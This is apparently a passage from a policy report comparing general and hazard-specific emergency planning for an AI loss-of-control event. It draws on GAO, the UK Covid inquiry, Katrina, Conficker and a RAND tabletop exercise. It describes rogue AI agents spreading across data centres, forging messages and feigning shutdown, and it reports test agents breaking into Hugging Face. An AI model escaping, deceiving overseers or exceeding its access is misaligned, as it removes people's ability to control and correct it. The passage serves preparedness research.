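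In the pandemic scenario, for example, the critical tasks included giving immunisations and coordinating medical services. One of the resulting capabilities was mass prophylaxis, getting preventive treatment to everyone affected in time to save lives. The department specified the outcome it wanted from each capability but not which agency should provide it, so a town could use its own staff to meet a target or arrange help from elsewhere.

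Some state and local officials doubted that a list made up mostly of terrorist attacks was a sensible basis for preparation. The department replied that the scenarios were not predictions and that it had not ranked them by risk. They were meant to cover the whole range of response requirements with as few scenarios as possible. The Homeland Security Council had therefore left out events for which the country already had well-developed responses, and events that would require only some of the capabilities needed for another scenario. It omitted floods, for example, although they were the country's most frequent natural disaster.

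GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities needed for terrorist attacks were also needed for natural disasters and accidents. Of the six specific to terrorism, five concerned prevention, such as analysing intelligence, and the sixth was protecting critical infrastructure. All the response and recovery capabilities were useful for other hazards too. Homeland security officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks would arise in any scenario. One expert described the work at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 as five familiar routines carried out together: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

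GAO asked responders how similar responding to terrorism was to responding to other disasters. Of the 54 departments that answered, 37 said it was very similar or more similar than different. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so this shows only what those departments thought.

The figure of 30 out of 36 is also a weaker measure of how similar emergencies are than it seems. GAO counted a capability as all-hazards if it had a use outside terrorism, even if most disasters did not require it. Bomb disposal qualified because police do it routinely, and quarantine qualified because epidemics occur naturally, but neither is much use after an earthquake. The overlap also depends on how broadly capabilities are grouped, and a planner who uses broad enough groups can make almost any two emergencies look alike. The department had combined weapons of mass destruction with ordinary hazardous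 materials, which made the combined capability all-hazards by definition. If it had listed them separately and GAO had counted the weapons capability as specific to terrorism, the result would have been 30 out of 37.

### What a missing scenario could hide

Because the department derived its tasks from the scenarios, a capability could enter the list only if at least one scenario required it. None of the 15 scenarios, which date from 2005, involved loss of control of an AI system. The cyberattack was the closest, and it would have led planners to some of the same work, such as restoring damaged computer systems. But a human attack gives planners little reason to prepare to find every running copy of an AI system, or to keep a city's power off so that the system cannot restart. If only loss of control requires those tasks, a planner could follow the procedure correctly and never list them.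 The cascading disaster that federal planners later used to set requirements for response and recovery has the same limitation.

Adding a scenario would not be enough to make the country ready, because the capabilities it calls for also have to be funded. The 15 scenarios included a major hurricane, yet hurricane damage overwhelmed the Gulf Coast in 2005. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) observed that the department's response might have been predicted from what local responders had told GAO. Many had complained that the department's programmes focused too heavily on terrorism. That year, almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders went to three programmes aimed at terrorism, largely because Congress and the president had made it the priority.

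The high overlap also supports the opposite conclusion, that a loss-of-control scenario would add little. The terrorist attacks on the list ranged from nerve gas to contaminated food, yet all 12 produced only six capabilities with no use outside terrorism. A sixteenth scenario might add one or two more, and the cyberattack scenario might already cover those. On this view, planners would do better to improve the shared capabilities, which they know they will use, than to spend months on an event that may never happen. The argument for general plans is strong because each new scenario is likely to add less as the list grows.

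However, counting shared capabilities gives each one equal weight, and some matter far more than others. Davis asked planners to identify the critical components of a mission, without which it fails. In the example of the state with $10 million, stopping the rogue AI attack required three capabilities. The officials already had two, the generators and the repair team, but could not stop the attack without the third.

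GAO's results show where such a gap is most likely. The overlap was complete in response and recovery, which deal with damage, but all five prevention capabilities were specific to terrorism. GAO explained that authorities with the right intelligence can stop a deliberate attack in advance, whereas nobody knows how to prevent a hurricane. Of the 52 departments that answered its question about prevention, 29 said terrorism was more different than similar, or very different. Responders would also have to stop a rogue AI at its source, so the overall figure of 30 out of 36 is least informative about that part of the response, which is the most disputed.

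Planners could use the Homeland Security Council's rule for leaving out scenarios to decide between the two conclusions. They would write a loss-of-control scenario, identify its tasks and check whether existing scenarios already require all of them. If any tasks were new, planners would ask whether the response could succeed without them. If it could, they might need only a few new cases within the cyberattack scenario. If even one new task was essential, a high overlap on the other tasks would not make up for its absence from existing scenarios.

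Planners would also have to check that shared capabilities, such as communications, still worked against an AI system that could forge messages. The National Research Council criticised Cold War planners for assuming that forces built for the largest threats could also handle smaller ones. Emergency planners would repeat that mistake if they assumed preparing for a nuclear attack or major cyberattack had prepared them for a rogue AI.

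Mazarr and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon keep producing a broad range of rough scenarios and study in depth only the ones that leaders found most useful. Emergency planners could do the same for loss of control, starting with a few pages and a list of tasks rather than a finished plan. They could then vary how much warning responders get, how many copies of the system are running, whether its developer can still shut it down, and whether responders can trust their own networks. A task that is essential in most of these scenarios would be a good candidate for funding, even if planners never agreed on which scenario was most likely.

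## How have general and hazard-specific plans performed in real emergencies?

Britain entered 2020 with a general crisis framework, a detailed plan for an influenza pandemic and an international reputation for being well prepared, but the pandemic that arrived was caused by a coronavirus. The public inquiry has since produced an unusually full record of what can happen when a government with a hazard-specific plan faces a slightly different hazard.

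### Britain's influenza plan

Hallett (2024) concluded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with influenza. Its planners assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if no effective treatment was available, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020. They also assumed that nobody could contain a new virus where it started or when it reached Britain, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and did little to prepare for stopping the virus.

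Officials thought the plan would also work for other respiratory diseases, a belief summed up in the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything". The health service had a separate programme for rare and deadly infections such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. Its staff routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them, but only in small outbreaks. Covid-19 spread as widely as influenza, but controlling it required the methods used against SARS, which nobody had prepared to use across a whole country.

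| Task | What planners had assumed or prepared | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the spread | Containment would fail, and healthy people should carry on as normally as possible | Governments tried to slow or reverse the spread |
| Restricting movement | Voluntary advice, with legal force only as a last resort | Ministers ordered people to stay at home, without guidelines on when to do so |
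| Testing, tracing and isolating | Small outbreaks only | No system was ready to expand |
| Supporting the economy | The Treasury had no specific plan for a pandemic | Ministers set up job, loan and sick-pay schemes during the crisis |
| Leading the government | The health department | The Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office took over co-ordination |

The government abandoned the strategy almost as soon as the pandemic began. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who gave evidence to the inquiry, said officials improvised lockdown in real time. The official in charge of pandemic preparedness at the health department from 2018 told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

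From 2008 to 2019, the government's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, but Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed. When she asked for the plan, the government could not produce it. She received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for SARS and for MERS, a related disease. An entry for AI in a risk register could similarly mislead anyone who checks preparedness by reading lists of plans.

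### Was the plan too specific?

Much of what failed in Britain during Covid-19 was a plan for one disease, although the pandemic is often used as an argument against all-hazards planning. The planners had also relied on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each type of outbreak. The influenza scenario was a huge pandemic that nobody tried to stop, and the scenario for new infectious diseases was an outbreak about as contagious as SARS, which basic contact tracing would control. Neither scenario covered a new disease that spread across the world and required contact tracing on a national scale, the same kind of gap that Davis found in planning with point scenarios.

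Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, thought that planning to deal with mass illness instead of preventing it was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. If he was right, a coronavirus plan that took the same approach would have failed too, and an influenza plan with serious measures to stop the spread might have worked fairly well. Hancock had run the department for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, said that he "half" agreed. Whitty wanted more thought about how to stop a pandemic and a practical plan for what to do if that failed.

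Hancock's argument matters for AI because a government could repeat the same mistake in a dedicated plan. A plan for AI loss of control could deal only with hospitals and blackouts after an AI attack and include no means of stopping the AI system.

The lesson drawn by the officials who ran the response may seem to favour general planning. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, said it had relied too much on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said that nobody could keep a specific response ready for every possible emergency, but that some generic capabilities were important for all of them.

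However, many of these capabilities are generic only across diseases. A laboratory network that can test for any virus can help in any viral pandemic but is of little use in a flood. The equivalent for AI might be a team that can trace and isolate hostile software, whether a criminal or an AI system is directing it. Such a team would be more general than one trained on a single company's models but much more specialised than a county's emergency staff.

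SARS and MERS had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and Hallett rejected the claim by several departments and witnesses that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight. But she accepted that no country could reasonably be fully ready for a pandemic of this size caused by an unknown virus. She also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood, since it is hard to estimate and an unlikely event can still be disastrous. That advice favours at least some preparation for a rogue AI. After the AI agent incidents of 2026, ministers would also find it harder to claim that one was unforeseeable.

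The comparison with AI has limits. A virus can mutate, but it can't read a government's plans or hide from people looking for it, as an AI system might. The pandemic also left time to improvise. Doctors detected the first cluster of cases in Wuhan in late December 2019, about 12 weeks before the UK government announced its stay-at-home order. Even with that much time, officials were inventing the policy as they went. An AI system that could copy itself between data centres might leave them only hours to respond.

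### Central co-ordination and specific plans

Hallett recommended that the government stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for whole-system emergencies such as pandemics. The health department might decide Britain needed border quarantine facilities, but it couldn't make the Home Office build them. It also couldn't settle a dispute with the Treasury over how much to pay people who had to stay at home. She wanted the Cabinet Office to lead instead, because it acts with the Prime Minister's authority.

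She cited a government review from February 2022, which found that the lead-department approach could stall when a new form of crisis did not fit within one department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. A rogue AI, which the British list assigns to no department, would be this kind of crisis.

Hallett also asked for a single UK-wide strategy for these emergencies, with a dedicated section on each one. Every section would cover a wide range of scenarios and responses, and the harm that the responses could do. Governments would reassess the strategy at least every three years. The 2011 strategy had gone almost a decade without an update, although officials had noted in 2018 and 2019 that it needed one.

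In January, the UK Government (2025) declined to abolish lead departments. It argued that the body responsible for a sector day to day knows it best and has the best contacts. But it agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks that the National Security Risk Assessment rates as catastrophic.

The UK Government (2025) reported that by July the Cabinet Office was co-leading on every whole-system risk and had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic one. Each plan gives indicative thresholds for moving to a response led by the Cabinet Office and describes the structures, roles and data the response would need.

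The government rejected the single strategy as unwieldy and a poor fit with devolution. It said its Resilience Action Plan, risk assessment and new operational plans together covered everything Hallett had asked for. In effect, Britain kept the general framework described in the Amber Book and added short plans for particular risks, which is close to the annex option for AI. The government chose this arrangement after a catastrophe, but it has not yet been tested in one. The operational plans are internal, so outsiders cannot judge their quality. Officials would write one for AI loss of control only if they first rated that risk as catastrophic.

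Planning by route of transmission, as the health department did in its new plans, may keep plans from being too specific. The department began with a response plan for respiratory diseases in general, which it intended to adapt for diseases that spread by other routes. The route determines much of what responders have to do, so it is a more useful basis for a plan than the name of a virus. AI planners could likewise plan around where a system is running and how it spreads, since they are unlikely to know in advance which model will cause an emergency.

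The government is also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering to pilot a different order of planning, in which planners consider the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios while they assess risk. If the method works, it could reveal gaps that planners would miss if they considered only a single worst case.

### A change of lead in the United States

American pandemic plans gave the lead to the Department of Health and Human Services, with FEMA in support. In March 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency, and within a week the White House had put FEMA in charge of co-ordinating the federal response. FEMA brought an established command system, experience of moving supplies and close links with the states. The White House turned to these strengths of all-hazards management when the outbreak grew beyond what the health department could handle.

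American disaster planning relies on unaffected places to help affected ones, but in the spring of 2020 almost every state wanted the same masks and ventilators. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that FEMA had lacked reliable data for allocating scarce medical supplies. An AI attack on networks across the country could cause a similar shortage of specialists, with utilities and hospitals all asking for the same few people at once.

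The White House also had a more specific document, a playbook for emerging infectious diseases that National Security Council staff wrote in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It listed the questions officials should ask at each stage of an outbreak, the decisions that would follow and the agencies responsible, and it named new coronaviruses among the threats. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed the playbook. An administration official replied that it was dated and that newer policies had replaced it.

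Officials didn't use the playbook, so nobody can say whether it would have helped. But its disuse shows how easily a specialised plan can lapse when the people who wrote it leave. A dedicated AI plan held by a small White House team would run the same risk at every change of president, whereas an annex that FEMA staff exercised regularly would be more likely to survive.

### Hurricane Katrina and the focus on terrorism

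In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina showed how preparing for one threat can weaken the response to another. At the time, most federal grants to first responders went to counterterrorism programmes. Michael Brown, FEMA's director during the storm, later told senators that natural disasters had become the "stepchild" of the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Chertoff, who ran the department, rejected the charge.

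The Senate committee that investigated the disaster partly supported Brown's complaint. It found that FEMA was unprepared for a catastrophe on this scale and that its relations with state and local officials had deteriorated. The committee attributed this partly to the transfer of some preparedness grants from FEMA to another part of the department. But it blamed officials at every level for ignoring long-standing warnings, making poor decisions and failing to lead, and it also criticized Brown's own leadership.

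The failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina did not come from a lack of scenarios. In 2004, FEMA paid for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which officials planned for a major hurricane striking New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck a year later.

Judging by Katrina, taking money from FEMA's logistics or its work with the states to pay for a dedicated AI plan could leave the country worse prepared for everything else, including the blackouts that a rogue AI might cause. The experience of Katrina is of little use for working out how to stop the AI system itself.

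### Readiness scores in Israeli hospitals

Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) tried to measure how often preparing for one emergency helps with another, which case studies can't show. In *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, they scored each of 24 Israeli hospitals on its readiness for three kinds of event: mass-casualty events (such as bombings), toxic chemical releases, and biological events (such as pandemics).

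Experts from the health ministry and the military's Home Front Command reviewed each hospital's written procedures and then visited the hospital. They used 490 measures, of which 239 applied to all three events and the rest to only one. The measures covered written procedures, training and drills, staff knowledge, and equipment. The researchers weighted the scores by the importance a panel had given each measure.

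Hospitals that ranked high in readiness for one type of event tended to rank high for the others. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.548 between mass casualties and chemical releases, 0.541 between mass casualties and biological events, and 0.458 between chemical and biological events. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that each pair of rankings has in common, which is about 30%, 29% and 21%. Most of the variation in hospitals' readiness for one type of event was therefore unrelated to their readiness for another.

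The results for separate types of preparation are more informative. The table shows how preparation for a chemical release correlated with overall readiness for each event. A dash means the researchers found no statistically significant correlation.

| Preparation for a chemical release | Readiness for a chemical release | Readiness for mass casualties | Readiness for a biological event |
|---|---|---|---|
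| Training and drills | 0.844 | 0.519 | 0.524 |
| Written procedures | 0.667 | – | – |
| Equipment | 0.749 | – | – |
| Staff knowledge | – | – | – |

Hospitals with good chemical drills tended to be readier for all three events, while those with good chemical equipment were reliably readier only for chemicals. This fits the idea of a shared base with specialised additions. But the sample was small, so there may be a weak relationship where a dash appears. The figures for readiness for a chemical release also need care, because that overall score included each type of preparation. If the 239 shared measures counted towards all three scores, they would also have raised the correlations between events.

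Adini and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown cause and effect. Strong leadership could make a hospital good at every kind of preparation, even if one kind didn't help with another. They nevertheless advised policymakers to discourage separate plans for each type of emergency. Their evidence doesn't support that advice, because Israel had told all its hospitals to follow an all-hazards policy, and the study had no group with separate plans for comparison. The study also left out radiological events, for which seven referral hospitals had their own doctrine.

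Readiness scores also don't measure outcomes. A commentary in the same journal issue, *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, described the evidence for much of health emergency preparedness as scant and noted that it was hard to link preparations to fewer deaths or injuries. For AI, the study gives some reason to expect that regular drills would be useful whatever the emergency, but no reason to expect that a well-drilled hospital or government would know how to find and stop an AI system.

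### Planning for the top hazards

Some researchers think the all-hazards approach has received too little scrutiny. Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg argued in *Top hazards approach* (2020) that it often produces disappointing results in practice, particularly in preparing the public. They proposed planning around the few most important hazards instead. In *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning* (2021), Peleg, Bodas and colleagues extended the criticism to the pandemic.

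The criticism that all-hazards advice is too vague for the public is plausible. A household told to "prepare for anything" may do nothing, but it can follow advice to "keep three days of water in case of an earthquake." This criticism applies less to a national response team, whose members train professionally and can learn both general and hazard-specific routines.

Covid-19 also provides only limited support for the top-hazards approach. British health officials had largely followed it by concentrating on influenza, the disease that experts considered the greatest risk. Their choice was defensible, and influenza remains a leading threat, but they lacked the means to control a disease lower on the list.

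Planners who use past disasters to decide which hazards need their own plans might leave out AI. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000*, a 2025 study, urged hospitals to give priority to extreme temperatures, floods and storms, as well as disasters that overlap with them. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it is based on past disasters, none of which involved a rogue AI. Planners who ranked hazards by their worst possible effects might put AI near the top, but they would have to defend a ranking based largely on judgement.

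Planning for single hazards also caused problems when other disasters struck during the pandemic. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) examined India, Japan and the Philippines, where evacuation centres did not have enough tents, face masks, disinfectant or partitions. Disaster agencies had prepared to shelter people from one hazard at a time, but crowding them together could spread the virus. Containing a rogue AI could create a similar conflict if officials had to cut the power during a heatwave or a winter storm.

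## Which demands of a rogue AI would existing capabilities meet?

The case for preparing specifically for a rogue AI rests mainly on five tasks. Responders would have to recognise that an AI system was causing the damage, find all its copies, act against something that adapts, communicate over networks it may have entered, and confirm that it was gone. Most of these tasks are agent-specific in Quarantelli's sense, meaning that the hazard itself creates them. Communication is a generic task, but a rogue AI would make it much harder.

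Every part of the response to a rogue AI has some precedent, though no single precedent covers all of it. Police trace terrorists, security firms hunt for hidden software, and health agencies decide when an epidemic is over.

### Recognising that an AI is the cause

Terrorism investigators already trace attacks to the people behind them by analysing explosives, phones and computer networks and comparing what they find with the methods of known groups. The same digital forensics would help after an attack by AI agents. But signs that an AI system was involved would not show who was responsible, because a state or a criminal gang could be directing it. To conclude that an AI had gone rogue, investigators would have to show that nobody was directing it, which is harder than finding a culprit.

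The company that built the system would probably hold much of the best evidence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection relied on developers' tests before a model's release and their monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an openly released model without being monitored. Governments and developers also had no agreed list of warning signs.

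Even a developer can be slow to notice a loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined an AI company whose worried employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. They proposed a hotline with staff trained to recognise an AI emergency, and regular government interviews with employees of the leading developers. Both measures would require little new infrastructure, but they depend on someone at the company having noticed the problem.

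Once officials suspect that an AI system is behind an incident, they have to decide whether the incident is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since offered a scale of warning levels. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed fundamentally and corrective measures don't work. A government that waited for level 5 would act too late, so the lower levels matter more. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases.

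The missing threshold is only partly an AI problem. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) recommended that government and industry agree on how to tell when an ordinary cyber incident is serious enough to activate their joint plans. A threshold based on how far an attack has spread and what it has disabled would work whether a person or an AI system was behind it. Gruetzemacher adds that a catastrophic loss of control may be easier to detect than a small one, but some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

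### Finding every copy

The strongest precedent is Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. It turned millions of Windows computers into a botnet, a network of infected machines that an outsider can command. Each machine looked for instructions at a changing list of internet addresses. Security companies and researchers formed a working group and, with help from the organisations that run internet domains, took control of those addresses before the worm's author could use them. The infected machines kept contacting the addresses, so the defenders could also see roughly where the machines were.

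Machines infected with Conficker could do nothing without instructions, so they had to contact the outside world, which revealed them. A rogue AI agent might not reveal itself this way, because it could work from goals it already had.

Searches for radioactive material have a similar advantage over searches for software. A lost radioactive source emits radiation constantly, so a team with detectors can sweep a road or a scrapyard and find it unless it is shielded. A running AI system also leaves physical traces, such as electricity use and network traffic, but so does every legitimate program in the same data centre.

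The search would be easier than the hunt for Conficker in one respect. The most capable AI models need specialised chips, so far fewer computers can run them than could run the worm. Responders could therefore start with a limited number of data centres. This would help them find only running copies, since a stored copy needs only disk space.

Tools for finding AI agents on company computers have begun to appear. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports tests of one such tool, run largely on synthetic agents and on the first author's own workstation. Searching a country's networks would be a much larger task.

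### Acting against something that adapts

Terrorists adapt too. They change targets, abandon phones they think the police are monitoring, and may time a second explosion for when rescuers arrive. Security services respond by arresting people, freezing their money, recruiting informants and threatening punishment. Most of these methods work only on people, so they would be useless against a program that nobody directs.

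Conficker's author also reacted to the defenders. A later version of the worm used addresses under many countries' domains, and the working group could block it only because the international organisations responsible for those domains cooperated. Events moved slowly enough for people to negotiate each step, but a rogue AI could try new routes while the defenders were still coordinating their response.

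Somani and colleagues concluded that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system. Containment could also fail if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it. Michael Vermeer of RAND judged that existing technical tools were unlikely to offer a reliable solution to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world.

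A criminal who directed thousands of AI agents would confront defenders with much the same speed and numbers as a rogue AI. A team that could stop that attack could do most of what stopping a rogue AI would require. But police might arrest the criminal and make him switch the agents off, an option they would not have with a rogue AI.

### Communicating over networks it may have entered

Existing practices address both a network that is down and one that an enemy is watching. Emergency services have long prepared for networks to fail, and after a hurricane they use radios, satellite phones and, if necessary, messengers. Firms that have been hacked learn not to discuss the breach over their own email, because the intruder may be reading it.

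Neither group usually has to deal with both problems across a whole country. A rogue AI might also imitate a colleague's voice or writing, so even with working communications, responders would need to verify each other, for example with code words or by meeting in person. These precautions are fairly cheap and would be just as useful against human attackers, so a general plan could include them without mentioning AI.

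### Confirming that it is gone

Health agencies have the clearest rules for declaring an emergency over. The World Health Organization usually waits 42 days after the last Ebola case, twice the longest expected incubation period. If nobody else falls ill in that time, the chain of infection has probably ended. The rule depends on the virus's incubation period, and there is no equivalent for AI, because a dormant copy could sit on a disk for years.

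The system's own report that it has stopped would also be weak evidence. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives the hypothetical example of a military logistics system that accepts an order to stop while another software agent keeps issuing changes on its behalf. It argues that operators should check independent records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that copies an organisation believes it has retired may keep running, and that no single party can enforce a shutdown of agents that have spread across many organisations.

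The Conficker worm suggests that defenders can sometimes manage without confirming that every copy is gone. The Conficker Working Group said in *Lessons Learned* (2010) that its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Microsoft had released a patch in October 2008, but about 30% of Windows systems were still vulnerable the following January, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. The group went on blocking the worm's addresses instead. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected, but the attackers had largely abandoned them.

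Indefinite containment worked because the worm depended on its author. A surviving copy of a rogue AI might resume the attack by itself, so responders would have more reason to remove every copy, but no good way to know when they had. The precedents cover removing every copy less well than the other four tasks. The task would be easier in an accidental loss of control, where Gruetzemacher thinks responders might only need to disable whatever lets the systems coordinate.

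Microsoft has credited the Conficker effort as the foundation for later operations that took down the Waledac, Rustock and Kelihos botnets. A capability built for one threat can be useful against others, which weakens the objection that preparing for a rogue AI would be wasted if one never appeared.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how officials might approach several of these tasks at once. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that required no preparation, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. An expert briefed the players, who then discussed options from their fictional staff and recommended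 a course of action.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, but only one of the 12 players in the third run had. Across all the runs, analysts filled about two-thirds of the places.

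In the first turn, the players learned of the cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. The options included military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

The second turn was set a week later. The players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. The agents did not communicate with anyone. Many players said that current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response to agents this widespread might be nearly impossible.

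The exercise's design partly explains this pessimism. It went straight from an unexplained attack to agents that were already everywhere, so the players never had the chance to contain a few hundred copies in two or three data centres. Existing cybersecurity teams would be most useful at that intermediate stage.

### Why the culprit decided the response

The players' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

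The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn might have ruined the best option in the second. Avoiding such mistakes is a stronger reason to invest in attribution than the wish to punish someone, and it applies to any attack where the attacker's identity is unclear.

The players did find some actions that they would take whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses:

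- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

These actions are "no-regret" only in the sense that they don't depend on who the culprit is. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and the centre might turn out to be clean. The players knew that emergency measures would have serious side effects but couldn't estimate them. They also wanted to know which systems were most vulnerable and whether they could shut those down without shutting down everything.

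Conficker supports acting before attribution. Its opponents kept the botnet's author from using it, even though they didn't know who the author was. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reported that they still named the lack of attribution as a key failing. Some technical containment can begin before a culprit is identified, unlike diplomacy or military force. A general cyber plan could therefore authorise the early steps, and more specific instructions could take over once investigators suspected an AI system.

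### The players' requests and FEMA's list

The players asked for seven capabilities and five playbooks, which are plans for particular parts of a response. The table compares each with the closest of FEMA's 32 core capabilities. Neither RAND nor FEMA has made this comparison, and the ratings are this report's judgement.

"Covered" means that responders already do something very similar under a core capability. "Partly covered" means that a core capability helps but lacks something essential. "Missing" means that nothing on the list gives responders a practical starting point, even if another department does the work. A dash in the second column means that Smith and colleagues don't say how many runs included the request.

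| Request | Runs that raised it | Closest core capability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | | |
| Shut down selected robots, vehicles and control systems together with the companies that make or run them | 4 | Interdiction and disruption | Partly covered |
| Analyse AI systems quickly, trace their origin and tell an accident from an attack | 4 | Forensics and attribution; situational assessment | Partly covered |
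| Deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis | – | None | Missing; a task for the armed forces |
| Counterattack against the rogue AI | 4 | Interdiction and disruption, in wording only | Missing |
| Communicate over secure and trusted channels | 1 | Operational communications | Partly covered |
| Switch to backup systems for finance, food and health care | 4 | Infrastructure systems; logistics and supply chain management | Covered |
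| Open a back channel to China about a rogue AI | 4 | None | Missing; a task for diplomats |
| **Playbooks** | | | |
| Inform and guide the public | 2 | Public information and warning | Covered |
| Arrange international cooperation | 4 | None | Missing; a task for diplomats |
| Shut down vulnerable infrastructure | – | Interdiction and disruption; infrastructure systems | Partly covered |
| Continue AI research and development during a cyberattack | 4 | Cybersecurity, for protecting the laboratories | Missing |
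| Set rules of engagement for novel threats | – | None | Missing |

Two requests are covered, four are partly covered and six are missing. Three of the six belong to foreign policy or defence, and FEMA never meant its list to include them. If existing work by diplomats and the armed forces counted as coverage, five requests would be covered and three missing. Because the totals depend on that choice, they are less useful than the reasons behind individual ratings.

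Rapid AI analysis is the hardest demand to rate, but "partly covered" fits better than "covered" or "missing". Situational assessment, which FEMA defines as informing decision makers about "the nature and extent of the hazard", applies to any hazard. However, forensics and attribution concerns only terrorist acts, and no core capability mentions examining an AI model. Investigators who can trace an intrusion through a network could do much of this analysis, but they would also need people who understand the model and have access to it. The players observed that most such people work for private companies, and they were unsure whether the government should hire its own or arrange to borrow them.

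It is also hard to say whether existing capabilities would meet the two requests for targeted shutdowns. FEMA's definition of interdiction and disruption includes halting threats and hazards, and power companies in fire-prone areas already cut electricity on purpose during dangerous winds. They have experience warning customers and helping people who depend on medical equipment at home. However, they know in advance which lines to switch off and can restore them when the wind drops. Responders to a rogue AI would have to work with many manufacturers, some of them abroad, and might have to keep systems off long after the visible danger had passed. Players in two runs raised security and civil rights concerns about the government being able to switch off so many products. A separate problem is who would have the legal power to order a shutdown.

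Counterattack rates as missing from FEMA's list because the definition that might seem to cover it includes the word "halt" but doesn't supply a method. The players' ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Isolating a data centre is really a targeted shutdown. Responders would have no comparable experience with the other ideas, and Vermeer's doubts about existing tools suggest that money alone might not provide the missing capability.

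The rating for secure communication could be raised to "covered" fairly easily. FEMA's definition already calls for communication by any available means, and many emergency services own radios that don't depend on the internet. The rating is lower because responders would need to verify who is speaking, which they could practise in an afternoon exercise. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the AI agents had probably entered the telecommunications network, even though the whole response in the second turn depended on coordinating with companies and other countries.

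Rating backup systems as covered, by contrast, may be too optimistic. Hospitals have generators and banks have backup data, but the players imagined finance, food and health care all needing their backups at once, so existing reserves might be far too small. A large cyberattack by a hostile state could cause the same shortage, however, so the need is for more of an existing capability rather than a new one. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for such resilience because AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

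A general plan also supplies the channel for public warnings and staff who know how to issue them, but someone would still have to decide what the warnings should advise. The players could not agree on what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

The *National Preparedness Goal* says core capabilities are expected to evolve as new challenges arise, so FEMA could broaden their written definitions to cover some of these gaps. Agencies would still need people trained for the wider tasks.

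Existing capabilities are strongest at keeping people supplied and informed, and weakest at understanding the AI system and stopping it. GAO found a similar division between response and prevention.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

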